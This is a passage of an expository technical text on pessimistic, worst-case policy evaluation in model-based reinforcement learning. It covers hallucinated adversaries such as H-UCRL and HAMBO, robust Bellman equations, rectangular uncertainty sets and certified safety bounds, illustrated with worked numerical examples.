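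The second player thus faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and the best total it can achieve is $V^{(p)}_\pi$. Standard algorithms can work on this problem entirely in simulation. Curi and colleagues call $\eta$ the hallucinating policy. It works against $\pi$ as a *hallucinated disturbance*, which acts like an outside force but exists only in the calculation.

The player picks $\eta$ before that step's noise $\omega$ occurs, so the calculation takes the worst case over epistemic uncertainty and the average over aleatoric uncertainty. If the player also controlled the noise, the result would often be useless, because normally distributed noise is unbounded.

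One can also search for the policy with the lowest pessimistic cost-value. That turns the problem into a game in which $\pi$ tries to lower the cost and $\eta$ tries to raise it:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\eta}\; C(\mu+\beta\,\Sigma\,\eta,\;\pi;\;x).$$

### A method first used for optimism

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced this rewriting in 2020 to plan for the best plausible outcome instead of the worst. Their algorithm, H-UCRL (hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning), chooses $\pi$ and $\eta$ together to maximise the reward. The agent therefore tends to try actions with uncertain results, and either gets the predicted reward or learns that it isn't there.

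This kind of optimism was already well understood in problems with finitely many states, where the UCRL algorithm had used it since 2010. Chowdhury and Gopalan proposed an optimistic algorithm for continuous problems with Gaussian-process models in 2019, but nobody could run it because it required a joint search over policies and models. H-UCRL avoids this joint search by giving an ordinary planner extra controls. If the car has one real control and two state variables, the planner works with three controls, but only the real one reaches the car.

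Optimism helped on a pendulum swing-up task that gives a reward only near the top and penalizes effort. Every method tested solved the task without the penalty, but only H-UCRL solved it at the highest penalty. The methods that average over models left the pendulum hanging because they estimated that the chance of reward was too small to justify the effort. Optimism made no difference on two robot-arm tasks with more informative rewards.

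Moving from optimism to pessimism only requires $\eta$ to maximise cost instead of reward, but an incomplete search then matters much more. An optimistic planner that misses the best $\eta$ explores somewhat less than it could have, whereas a pessimistic planner that misses the worst $\eta$ computes a cost that is too low and may not be an upper bound on the true cost. This is a serious concern when the adversary is a trained neural network.

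### The robust Bellman equation and rectangularity

Since the adversary's problem is a Markov decision process, it has a Bellman equation. Writing $d$ for the number of state dimensions,

$$V^{(p)}_\pi(x) = c(x) + \gamma \max_{\eta\in[-1,1]^d} \mathbb{E}\Big[V^{(p)}_\pi\big(\mu(x,\pi(x)) + \beta\,\Sigma(x,\pi(x))\,\eta + \omega\big)\Big].$$

This *robust Bellman equation* differs from the ordinary one only in the maximum, which is over $d$ numbers at a single state. This is far easier than searching over whole functions. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the corresponding step in finite problems as a "local optimization problem".

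As with the ordinary equation, one can solve this equation by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. If two guesses differ by at most $D$ at every state, their updated versions differ by at most $\gamma D$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 50 rounds shrink the error by a factor of almost 200.

The first guess matters for safety. When costs are never negative, starting from zero approaches the worst-case cost from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. Starting from the highest possible cost, $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, approaches it from above, so every estimate is a valid upper bound as long as the maximum at each state is exact.

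The equation lets the adversary pick the worst $\eta$ at each state independently of its choices at other states. This is valid only if every combination of such choices gives a model in the set. Sets with this property are called *rectangular*, because any x in a rectangle's range can be paired with any y in its range, unlike in a disc, where the allowed values of y depend on x. The plausible-model set is rectangular because its definition limits $f$ separately at each state and action.

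The idea comes from the theory of *robust Markov decision processes*, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie in an uncertainty set. Iyengar (2005) proved that the main results of dynamic programming, the family of methods built on Bellman equations, carry over to the worst case when this set is rectangular. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) measures uncertainty by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and gives a robust algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

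Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a record of past transitions to build an uncertainty set that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, then find the policy with the best worst case over that set. By the same argument as for the error band, the policy performs no worse than the calculated worst case with at least the chosen probability.

A rectangular set is *sa-rectangular* if the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, and *s-rectangular* if it chooses separately for each state but must choose the outcomes of all actions in that state jointly. The error band is sa-rectangular. For a deterministic policy, the distinction doesn't affect the evaluation, because the policy takes only one action in each state.

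*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the finite counterpart of the $\eta$ rewriting. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary has its own decision process, with the original states and with the permitted transition probabilities as actions. The adversary therefore has a best strategy that depends only on the current state. If the policy also depends only on the current state, the adversary gains nothing by switching models during a run.

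The bound therefore covers systems that change over time, provided they stay inside the band at every step. For example, if the band is wide enough to cover a car's dynamics on both asphalt and ice, the guarantee still holds when the car drives from one onto the other.

### A worked example

Consider a system with one state variable, no noise and a policy already built in. The fitted model is $x' = 0.5x$, the error band has a half-width of 0.1 everywhere, the cost is $|x|$ and the discount factor is 0.9. The true dynamics are $x' = 0.55x$. They differ from the model by $0.05|x|$, so they lie inside the band as long as $|x|$ is at most 2.

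From $x = 1$, the model predicts the states 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so the predicted discounted cost is $1/(1-0.9\times0.5) = 1.82$. The true cost is $1/(1-0.9\times0.55) = 1.98$, which the model understates by about 8 per cent.

The adversary always pushes the state away from zero, so that $|x'| = 0.5|x| + 0.1$. To solve the robust Bellman equation, try a solution of the form $V(x) = a|x| + b$:

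$$a|x| + b = |x| + 0.9\big[a(0.5|x|+0.1)+b\big].$$

Matching the terms in $|x|$ gives $a = 1/0.55 = 1.82$, and matching the constants gives $b = 0.9a = 1.64$. The pessimistic cost-value at $x = 1$ is 3.45, or 74 per cent above the true cost. The uncertainty contributes the constant $b$, which is the same for every starting state.

Much of the excess comes from behavior near zero. The true system settles at zero, where it incurs no cost, while the worst-case system settles at 0.2 and incurs a cost of 0.2 at every step. Suppose instead that we know the system stays at zero once it gets there, and that the model's error grows in proportion to the distance from zero. A band of $0.1|x|$ is then enough. The worst case becomes $x' = 0.6x$, and the pessimistic cost-value falls to 2.17.

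| Dynamics | Cost from $x=0$ | Cost from $x=1$ | Cost from $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, $0.5x$ | 0 | 1.82 | 3.64 |
| Truth, $0.55x$ | 0 | 1.98 | 3.96 |
| Worst case, band $0.1\lvert x\rvert$ | 0 | 2.17 | 4.35 |
| Worst case, band 0.1 | 1.64 | 3.45 | 5.27 |

With a safety budget of 2.5 and a start at $x = 1$, the policy is safe under the true dynamics. Its worst-case cost is within the budget for the proportional band but exceeds it for the constant band, even though both bands contain the true dynamics and are equally wide at $x = 1$.

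A longer horizon makes the difference much larger. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the true cost from $x = 1$ is 2.20. The proportional band gives 2.46, and the constant band gives 21.6 because its small permanent offset now counts for about 100 steps instead of 10.

### How this differs from $H_\infty$ control

An adversary who adds disturbances to a system was already familiar from $H_\infty$ control. There the adversary adds an input $w_k$ at each step and tries to maximise

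$$\sum_k \big(|z_k|^2 - \kappa^2 |w_k|^2\big),$$

where $z_k$ is the error that the engineer wants to keep small. The constant $\kappa$ sets how much the adversary pays for each unit of disturbance. Other minimax designs put a hard limit on $w_k$ instead. Either way, the engineer fixes the adversary's strength in advance, and measuring the system more carefully doesn't change it. This makes sense if $w_k$ stands for gusts of wind, which would still blow if the engineer had a perfect model of the car.

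The hallucinated disturbance represents uncertainty about the dynamics, so it shrinks as data accumulate. In the Gaussian-process example given earlier (with $\lambda = 1$), the adversary could shift a prediction by 2.7 at an input far from any data, but only by 0.27 at an input with 100 readings. In the worked example, if new data moved the model to $0.55x$ and narrowed the constant band to 0.01, the pessimistic cost-value at $x=1$ would drop from 3.45 to 2.16.

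The hallucinated disturbance's strength also depends on which states the policy visits. Since $\sigma$ is small in familiar states, minimising the pessimistic cost-value favours policies that stay in them. A disturbance of constant size gives no such incentive. The 2021 algorithm RH-UCRL combines the two kinds of adversary.

### The price of an adversary that need not be consistent

The plausible-model set contains many functions that could not describe any physical system, because its definition limits $f$ at each state separately and does not restrict how much $f$ can change between neighbouring states. When the band has a half-width of 0.1, a function in the set can jump by 0.2 between two states that are a millionth apart. The Gaussian-process theory excludes such functions by assuming a bound on the norm of $f^\star$, but this assumption is used only to calculate $\beta$, so the set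 defined by the resulting band still contains them.

The adversary can also combine properties that never occur together. Suppose a car brakes twice on the same road. The first time, it is approaching a queue and would stop too close to the car in front if the road were slippery. The second time, a loaded van is following closely, and the car would slow down too abruptly for the van if the road had good grip. Each event costs 1. Whatever the road's friction is, at most one of them can happen, so the true cost is at most 1 (ignoring the discount). An adversary that chooses the friction separately at each state makes the road slippery for the queue and grippy for the van, which gives a cost of 2.

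The worked example does not show this problem. From $x = 1$ the state stays positive, so the single smooth function $0.5x + 0.1$ produces the full worst case of 3.45. Requiring smoothness would not lower the figure, but knowing that the system stays at zero once there did.

The inconsistency becomes visible if we change the model to $x' = -0.5x$, so that the state changes sign at every step. The pessimistic cost-value at $x=1$ is still 3.45, but the adversary now needs an offset of $-0.1$ when the state is positive and $+0.1$ when it is negative. If the real error is a constant offset between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, its effects partly cancel from one step to the next, and the cost cannot exceed 2.26.

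Knowing how steep the true dynamics are would also tighten the regret bound that Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause prove for H-UCRL. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes. The bound contains the factor $(L_\sigma\beta)^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps in an episode and $L_\sigma$ limits how fast the uncertainty changes between states. With $L_\sigma = 1$, $\beta = 2.7$ and $N = 10$, this factor is about 20,000. If one knew in advance the largest slope $L_f$ of the true dynamics, a factor of $(L_f\beta)^{1/2}$ could replace it. Curi et al. consider requiring $L_f$ in advance restrictive and impractical, and accept the larger factor to get an algorithm that can run.

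Policies that learn as they act lose the most. In an example equivalent to one in Grand-Clément's notes, a driver repeatedly reaches a junction of two roads without knowing which is clear. Taking the clear road earns a reward of 1 after one step and returns the driver to the junction after another. If exactly one road is clear and stays clear, the driver can choose by coin toss the first time and take the clear road from then on. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this guarantees an expected return of 4.29, compared with 4.74 for a driver who knew which road was clear from the start.

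An adversary that chooses separately for each state and action can block both roads, which reduces the guarantee to zero. More generally, in finite problems with an sa-rectangular set, no policy that uses memory has a better worst case than the best memoryless policy. So testing a car's brakes to learn about the road doesn't improve the best achievable worst-case value, even though it may be the most sensible thing to do.

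### Restricting the adversary to coherent models

The obvious remedy is to make the adversary commit to one realistic model. This is easy when the unknown is a single number and the policy is fixed. If we know the true system in the worked example has the form $x' = \theta x$, the band of 0.1 on $|x| \le 2$ restricts $\theta$ to between 0.45 and 0.55. The worst of these values gives a cost of 1.98, which happens to equal the true cost.

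In general, coupling the choices at different states makes the worst case hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that evaluating even a fixed policy can then be NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many problems for which no fast method is known. The proof uses a traveller in a network of $n$ cities who earns a reward on each visit home. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. For every city, the probabilities of the roads leading out must sum to 1, and so must those of the roads leading in. The second condition couples the cities. The adversary tries to keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible. The discounted return can fall to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ only if some round trip visits every city exactly once. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a trip exists, which is known to be an NP-hard problem.

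Grand-Clément's notes include a proof that the robust Bellman equation gives the exact optimal worst case for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the uncertainty set is rectangular once mixtures of its members are included.

One can still apply the equation to a coupled set, but the result is then the worst case over a larger, rectangular set that contains it. This can only make the result more conservative, so a safety bound remains valid. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), which concerns planning by simulating many possible futures, explicitly takes this approach.

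Several authors have looked for sets in between. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, model every transition distribution as a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors. The states share these factors, so the adversary cannot change the transitions from one state without changing those from others. The worst case is easy to compute when the reward does not depend on the next state, and the cost $c(x)$ used here meets this condition.

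In that case, however, the coupling does not lower the worst case. Grand-Clément's later notes show that the Bellman equation is the same as if the adversary chose separately at every state and action. The most harmful version of each factor is the same wherever the factor appears, so having to use one version everywhere does not reduce the harm the adversary can do. If rewards do depend on the next state, the problem is NP-hard even with a single factor.

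*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) addresses the fully coupled problem, in which the adversary picks one transition model from an arbitrary set and must keep it for the whole run. It measures performance by the long-run average reward. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a finite set of functions drawn from a Gaussian process. Each function is a single consistent model, so this approach also rules out mixing models. Evaluating a policy under 100 draws takes 100 sets of simulations.

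When a policy carries information about its past, it matters whether the adversary must commit to one model. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) studies such policies under safety constraints and distinguishes a static adversary, which keeps one model for the whole run, from a dynamic one, which may choose again at every step. The dynamic adversary can exploit what has happened so far, but the paper adopts it because a constraint that holds against it also holds under each fixed model in the set, including the real system.

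A bound computed against a restricted adversary is guaranteed only if the real system satisfies the restriction. Suppose the real system in the worked example were $x' = 0.5x + 0.05$, perhaps because of a slightly miscalibrated actuator. Its true cost would be 2.64, which exceeds the bound of 1.98 computed by assuming dynamics of the form $\theta x$. The pessimistic cost-value of 3.45 would still be a valid bound, because the system lies well inside the band of 0.1.

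## Finding the worst case by training an adversary

Solving the robust Bellman equation exactly requires computing the worst-case cost at every state. That is easy in the one-dimensional example above, but not for a robot whose state has a dozen dimensions. For such problems, researchers usually represent $\eta$ with a neural network and train it by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues give a typical recipe in *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation Supplementary Material*. Their adversary has two hidden layers of 256 units and a squashing function that keeps its outputs between $-1$ and 1. They train it with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that improves a policy together with an estimate of that policy's value. In each round, they simulate 1,000 episodes of the adversary against $\pi$ and then take 1,000 gradient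 steps. Once training has converged, they average the results of 10,000 further simulated runs.

### Why a missed worst case is dangerous

The adversary $\hat\eta$ that training produces corresponds to a single function in the plausible-model set, so the cost under $\hat\eta$ cannot exceed the pessimistic cost-value. It may be higher or lower than the true cost. Training therefore gives only an estimate of the bound, and this estimate is too low if the search falls short of the worst case. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* criticizes earlier methods on the same grounds, noting that the worst-case search is generally intractable and that the heuristics used in its place lose the original guarantee.

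Sampling noise is a minor worry, because an average over 10,000 runs is typically off by a hundredth of the spread between single runs. No similar formula gives how far $\hat\eta$ falls short of the worst case.

Training an adversary can miss the worst case entirely. Suppose a car drives for 50 steps alongside a barrier one metre away, its policy does not correct sideways drift, and the error band lets the adversary shift the car by up to 2 centimetres per step. Pushing towards the barrier at every step causes a collision at the last one. An untrained adversary that pushes 2 centimetres left or right at random typically moves the car 14 centimetres, and its chance of reaching the barrier is about one in $10^{15}$. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, every simulated run has cost 0, so training has no signal with which to improve the adversary, and the reported worst-case cost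 is 0 when the true value is 1.

A cost that rises as the car nears the barrier would help the search. Training several adversaries from different starting weights and keeping the most damaging one would also help, since this can only bring the estimate closer to the bound. Even with both changes, the engineer would not know when to stop searching.

If even an imperfect adversary pushes the cost above the safety budget, then the policy exceeds the budget under at least one plausible model, and a better search would not change that. A policy that passes the test may still exceed the budget under a model this adversary did not find.

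How much a weak adversary matters depends on the slack in the bound. In the worked example with a constant band, the true cost from $x=1$ was 1.98 and the pessimistic cost-value was 3.45. An adversary that used only a tenth of its strength would give a value of 1.98, just enough to cover the true cost. If the true system were $x' = 0.5x + 0.1$, at the edge of the band, any adversary below full strength would underestimate the true cost.

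Random perturbations are a poor substitute for searching for the worst case. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) perturbed the actions of simulated walking robots, which tests outside disturbances rather than model uncertainty. Policies trained on recorded data did much worse under adversarial perturbations than under random ones, and on the four-legged Ant their average reward fell below zero.

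### HAMBO and its floor under the return

The most complete study of trained adversaries for evaluating policies is Rothfuss et al. (2023), which presents HAMBO (hallucinated adversarial model-based off-policy evaluation). The method takes a new policy that has not yet been run and a set of transitions recorded under another policy, often a human expert's. The aim is to find the largest lower bound on the new policy's expected return that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The same procedure tests a safety constraint when it is run on costs instead of rewards.

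The older approach, importance sampling, needs no model. It reweights the recorded rewards by how much more likely the new policy is than the old policy to take the recorded actions. If the new policy is 10 per cent more likely to take each action in a run, the weight after 100 steps is about 13,800, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Unlike HAMBO, importance sampling also needs the old policy's action probabilities, which are rarely available when the old policy was a person.

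Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward over $T$ steps, without a discount. HAMBO's value is the worst return over all disturbances:

$$\tilde J(\pi) = \min_{\eta}\, J(\pi;\ \mu+\beta\,\Sigma\,\eta).$$

When the model is well-calibrated, $\tilde J(\pi) \le J(\pi)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, because one choice of $\eta$ reproduces the true dynamics. This lower bound remains valid when the new policy visits regions the data doesn't cover, but it is low because the uncertainty there is large. A weak adversary sets the lower bound on returns too high, which is the opposite direction from the earlier error.

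### Switching between models or committing to one

Rothfuss and colleagues define three forms of the adversary, all built on five neural networks trained on the same data. The training includes a term that pushes the networks' predictions apart.

The continuous adversary is the $\eta$ described so far. Its printed formula limits the shift to $\tau^2\sigma^2$, where $\tau$ is the recalibration factor, whereas the general method uses $\beta\sigma$. If this is a misprint for $\tau\sigma$, the band extends one standard deviation to each side and would contain about 68 per cent of normally distributed errors at any one point. This is much weaker than containing the true dynamics everywhere at once.

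The switching adversary, HAMBO-DA1, chooses one of the five networks at every step and uses that network's prediction. It also needs training, which is done here with a version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm for problems with finitely many actions.

The committed adversary, HAMBO-DAinf, must choose one network and keep it for the whole run. Finding the worst case requires no training, only simulating the policy in each of the five networks and taking the lowest average return. With more than about 20 networks, Rothfuss and colleagues recommend using a low quantile of these averages instead of the minimum.

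The committed adversary is never more pessimistic than the switching one. Choosing network 3 at every step is one of the strategies open to the switching adversary, and so is every other commitment. A minimum over more strategies cannot be higher, so

$$\tilde J_{\text{DA1}}(\pi) \le \tilde J_{\text{DAinf}}(\pi).$$

Over 200 steps there are $5^{200}$ (about $10^{140}$) sequences of networks, and only five of them use the same network throughout. The inequality is guaranteed only for exact minima, so a badly trained switching adversary could violate it. In the experiments, the switching adversary's value was always strictly lower.

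Committing to one network removes the search error but makes the bound depend more on the networks' accuracy. The lowest of the five returns is a valid lower bound only if at least one network predicts a return no higher than the policy's real return. If all five share an error that overstates the return, the bound is too high.

Either discrete adversary can be stronger or weaker than the continuous one. Among five networks, one prediction can lie up to $2\sigma$ from the average. In the earlier example of five predicted speeds, the outlier of 14.5 metres per second was $1.9\sigma$ away, which a continuous adversary with a band of $1\sigma$ could not reach. But the continuous adversary can push each dimension of the state to its own extreme, while a discrete one has to use a single network's prediction for all dimensions.

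### How far below the truth the floor can lie

A valid floor may still be useless, since minus infinity is also a valid floor. Theorem 3.5 of the HAMBO paper limits the gap. It assumes that the dynamics, the reward, the policy and the uncertainty $\sigma$ all change at limited rates $L_f$, $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_\sigma$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi) \;\le\; C_n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\sigma_n(x,u)\|\big],$$

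$$C_n = \bar L_r\,(1+\sqrt d)\,\beta_n\,T^2\,\big(1+\bar L_f+(1+\sqrt d)\,\beta_n\bar L_\sigma\big)^{T-1}.$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits on the real system. Here $d$ is the number of state dimensions and $\bar L_r = L_r(1+L_\pi)$, with $\bar L_f$ and $\bar L_\sigma$ defined in the same way. Requiring more confidence raises $\beta_n$, which loosens the limit.

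The exponent reflects how errors compound from step to step. Here the simulated state may also drift into a region where $\sigma$ is larger, which gives the adversary a wider range of choices at the next step.

In a mild case with $d=1$, $\beta_n=2$, $\bar L_r=\bar L_f=1$ and $\bar L_\sigma=0.1$, the bracket equals 2.4, so $C_n = 4T^2\cdot 2.4^{\,T-1}$. The derivation in the supplement works without the leading 1 in the bracket, and dropping it lowers the base to 1.4.

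| Horizon $T$ | $C_n$ as stated | $C_n$ without the leading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.1 million | 8,300 |
| 20 | $2.7\times10^{10}$ | 960,000 |
| 100 | $1.7\times10^{42}$ | $1.2\times10^{19}$ |

At $T=10$, the theorem as stated guarantees a gap below 1 only if the average uncertainty is below about one millionth. For Gaussian processes, the rates follow from the kernel. With a squared-exponential kernel of length-scale 1, a norm bound of 2 and the multiplier of 2.7 from the earlier example, the base is 7.4 even if we drop the leading 1 and the policy ignores the state.

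The limit does shrink to zero with enough data under the right conditions. The consistency theorem (Theorem 3.8) states that $\tilde J(\pi)$ converges to $J(\pi)$ with probability 1 as the number of transitions $n$ grows. It requires that

- the reward and the policy change at limited rates;
- the true dynamics have a bounded norm, for a kernel that varies at a limited rate and whose information gain grows no faster than a power of $\log n$;
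- the data come from independent runs of the old policy;
- both policies stay within bounded regions, and the old policy's region contains the new one's.

The linear and squared-exponential kernels qualify, but the Matérn family does not because its information gain grows as a power of $n$. The proof also requires slightly more than the last condition provides, because the old policy must visit every region at least some fixed fraction as often as the new one does. Two policies can share a region without meeting this requirement.

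Rothfuss and colleagues give the rate for the two qualifying kernels as roughly $1/\sqrt n$, leaving out very large logarithmic factors. For the squared-exponential kernel, the squared gap is of order $(\log n)^{(m+1)(T+1)}/n$, where $m$ is the total number of state and action dimensions. With one state dimension, one action dimension and $T=10$, the exponent is 33. Ignoring constants, this expression stays below 1 only once $n$ exceeds about $10^{74}$. The theorem shows that the method converges to the right answer, but it does not explain why the floor is often tight with a few hundred transitions.

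### What happened in the experiments

In the simplest experiment, a point moves in a plane from $(-2,0)$ to a goal at $(2,0)$, with a forbidden disc of radius 1 around the origin. Each policy heads straight for a waypoint $(0,y)$ and then straight for the goal. The path cuts through the disc when $y$ is below 1.155. The data came from a noisy policy with $y=1.6$, whose path stays well clear of the disc.

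The next policy tested, with $y=1.1$, is unsafe because its true path comes within 0.96 of the origin and so just enters the disc. In a simulation using the average prediction, the path stayed outside the disc and the policy passed. HAMBO's adversary bent the path into the disc within the error band, and the policy failed. A policy with $y=1.2$ is safe, but it clears the disc by only 0.03 and might well have failed the adversarial test too.

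A second set of experiments used Gaussian processes and a horizon of 100 steps on a similar point-navigation task and on Pendulum, which involves swinging up and balancing a pendulum. The transitions were spread evenly over the states and actions. With fewer than about 150 transitions, the adversary in the navigation task sometimes steered the point out of the region with data, where the adversary had even more freedom, and the lower bound fell far below the true return. With several hundred transitions, the bound came close to the true return on both tasks.

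For the neural networks, the researchers added Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. They recorded data with mediocre policies and usually evaluated one of the best. They ran each setting with 5 random seeds.

| Task | Varying the data | Varying the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, Hopper | 10,000 to 1 million transitions, $T=200$ | $T=100$, 200 and 400, with 100,000 transitions |
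| HalfCheetah | 100,000 to 4 million transitions, $T=100$ | $T=100$ and 150, with 4 million transitions |

All three adversaries gave a valid lower bound on the return for every setting and seed. The comparison methods, which average over the same model uncertainty, often overestimated the return, especially on Hopper. Two of them differ from HAMBO's discrete adversaries only in choosing the network at random, once per step or once per run, so pessimism accounts for the difference in results.

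More data generally brought the floors closer to the true return. The committed adversary did better than the switching one and did particularly well on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The continuous adversary gave the tightest floor on Pendulum.

Longer horizons loosened the floors, though much less than the theorem allows. The loosest floors were for Pendulum at 400 steps. With returns scaled so that the true value was 1, both discrete adversaries gave floors below the chart's lower limit of about $-0.5$. The simulated runs had probably left the region with data, and outside it the adversary could do almost anything. Such a floor is valid, but relying on it would mean rejecting a good policy.

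These results are encouraging but few. When all five independent runs in a setting succeed, the failure rate there could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The runs across settings add to the evidence, but they share tasks, network designs and ways of collecting data.

Rothfuss and colleagues also trained policies against the adversary, looking for the one with the highest worst-case bound. On two HalfCheetah datasets from a standard benchmark, the continuous version scored 37.1 and 66.9, against 39.5 and 77.9 for the best competing method. Somewhat lower scores are expected, since the policy with the highest bound need not have the highest return. We can't tell from the scores whether the bounds held for policies chosen this way.

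### Newer tests

Most later work with adversarial models also trains policies instead of checking them. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) generates training data by letting a second player choose among an ensemble's predictions at each step, much like the switching adversary. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) adjusts the model itself with gradient steps that lower the policy's value, while a second term keeps the model close to the recorded data. A high final score in such work is evidence that pessimism helps training, but not that the computed worst case was a bound.

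*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* comes closer, since it reports whether policies that passed the model test, which required safety under each of 30 sampled functions, also stayed within the safety limit on the system itself. They did so throughout training across five seeds, both on Pendulum and on Cartpole, where a moving cart swings up a pole. Policies checked only against the average prediction violated the limit on both tasks.

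They also ran the method on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions per second and has to drive around a stack of tyres. Here the models were neural networks, and the constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car stayed within that limit throughout online training, while a version that relied on the average estimate lost more energy in collisions. The experiment used three seeds and began with a model fitted to real driving data.

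### Getting a guaranteed bound back

A certified bound requires a calculation whose errors can only make the bound more conservative. For small problems, one can divide the state space into cells and solve the resulting finite problem exactly. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) builds an *interval Markov decision process*, which gives lower and upper limits on the probability of moving from one cell to another. These limits account for model error, the unknown position within a cell, and noise, so a policy that is safe under the worst probabilities they permit is also safe in the continuous system.

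The adversary can find those worst probabilities just by sorting the cells by future cost. Suppose three cells have future costs of 0, 1 and 10, and their probabilities lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.9, 0.05 to 0.3 and 0.02 to 0.1. The adversary starts every cell at its lower limit, then distributes the remaining 0.43, starting with the highest-cost cell and giving each as much as its range allows. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the worst expected cost is 1.3.

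The drawback is the number of cells. At 100 cells per dimension, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 cells, and Hopper, with eleven, needs $10^{22}$. Using fewer, larger cells widens the intervals and loosens the bound.

A search can also come with a convergence guarantee. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds random noise to each gradient step so that the adversary can escape a local worst case. On average, the search converges to the global worst case. However, the number of steps the guarantee requires grows exponentially, which is impractical for large problems.

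Another option is to compute, for each future step, a region that is certain to contain the state, called an over-approximated *reachable set*. Adding up the highest cost in each region gives an upper bound on the total cost. Computing these regions step by step treats the model's errors at successive steps as unrelated, which makes the regions grow. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) show this for a simulated car changing lanes. The regions from an earlier method, which encloses the states in ellipsoids, grew exponentially. They were extremely large within 14 steps (0.84 seconds) and too large to compute with after that.

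Prajapat and colleagues instead draw many whole functions from the Gaussian process and simulate each one. They prove how many draws make it likely that at least one function lies within $\epsilon$ of the true dynamics everywhere. They then surround each simulated path with a ball that allows for $\epsilon$ and the noise, and the resulting regions contain the true path. With enough draws, these regions were tight enough for the car's whole 51-step manoeuvre.

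The researchers tried 200, 20,000 and 20 million draws because the number needed rises steeply as $\epsilon$ shrinks. A simulated pendulum needed only 70 draws, but one step of the controller's optimisation took about 105 milliseconds, and the pendulum needs a new action every 15 milliseconds. The guarantee also assumes bounded noise and a known norm bound. The researchers used simulation to estimate one quantity in the formula for the number of draws.

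The proof behind *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same idea for expected costs. To allow for the gap between the true dynamics and the nearest draw, the method lowers the safety budget by

$$\zeta\,\sqrt d\;\frac{T^2 c_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\zeta$ is the size of that gap, $c_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. This grows with the square of the horizon and not exponentially, because normally distributed noise blurs small differences between models. It is still demanding. With $d=4$, $T=100$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, a gap of 0.001 lowers the budget by 200, although no run can cost more than 100. With a norm bound of 2 and 95 per cent confidence, the theory also asks for at least 9,000 draws, even before counting those needed to make $\zeta$ small. The experiments used 30.

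*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) avoids sampling by passing uncertainty sets through the Gaussian process analytically. According to the paper, these calculations can become demanding above about 20 dimensions.

With neural networks, one can keep the trained adversary and check its result afterwards. Training usually produces an estimate $W(x)$ of the worst-case cost from each state. Suppose that $W$ is never negative, that costs are never negative either, and that at every state

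$$W(x) \;\ge\; c(x) + \gamma \max_{\eta\in[-1,1]^d} \mathbb{E}\big[W(x')\big].$$

Then $W$ is an upper bound on the pessimistic cost-value, regardless of how it was obtained. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly can only lower $W$, and the result never falls below the worst-case cost. If the inequality fails by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere, adding $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to $W$ makes it hold. At $\gamma=0.99$, a failure of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound.

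The requirement is hard to verify at every state, since checking a million sampled states proves nothing about the rest. Verification software checks a whole box of states at once by computing a range for each unit's output, layer by layer through the network. Simple versions ignore how quantities are related. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, they put $x - x$ between $-1$ and 1, although it is always 0, and such excess accumulates from layer to layer. Splitting the box into smaller ones reduces the excess, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does for a grid.

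Research on verifying learned dynamics covers both Gaussian processes and neural networks. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) cites several examples, including work by Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) on controllers for stochastic neural-network models. Even a perfect verifier would certify only the worst case within the error band.

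## Replacing the adversary with a penalty for uncertainty

A cheaper approach does without the adversary. It simulates the policy only on the average model $\mu$, and at each step adds a multiple $\lambda$ of the model's uncertainty to the cost:

$$V^{\lambda}_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(c(x_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(x_k,\pi(x_k))\|\big)\Big], \qquad x_{k+1}=\mu(x_k,\pi(x_k))+\omega_k .$$

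The norm $\|\sigma\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties in all state dimensions. Evaluating a fixed policy requires no search, so averaging enough simulated runs gives its penalised cost to any desired precision.

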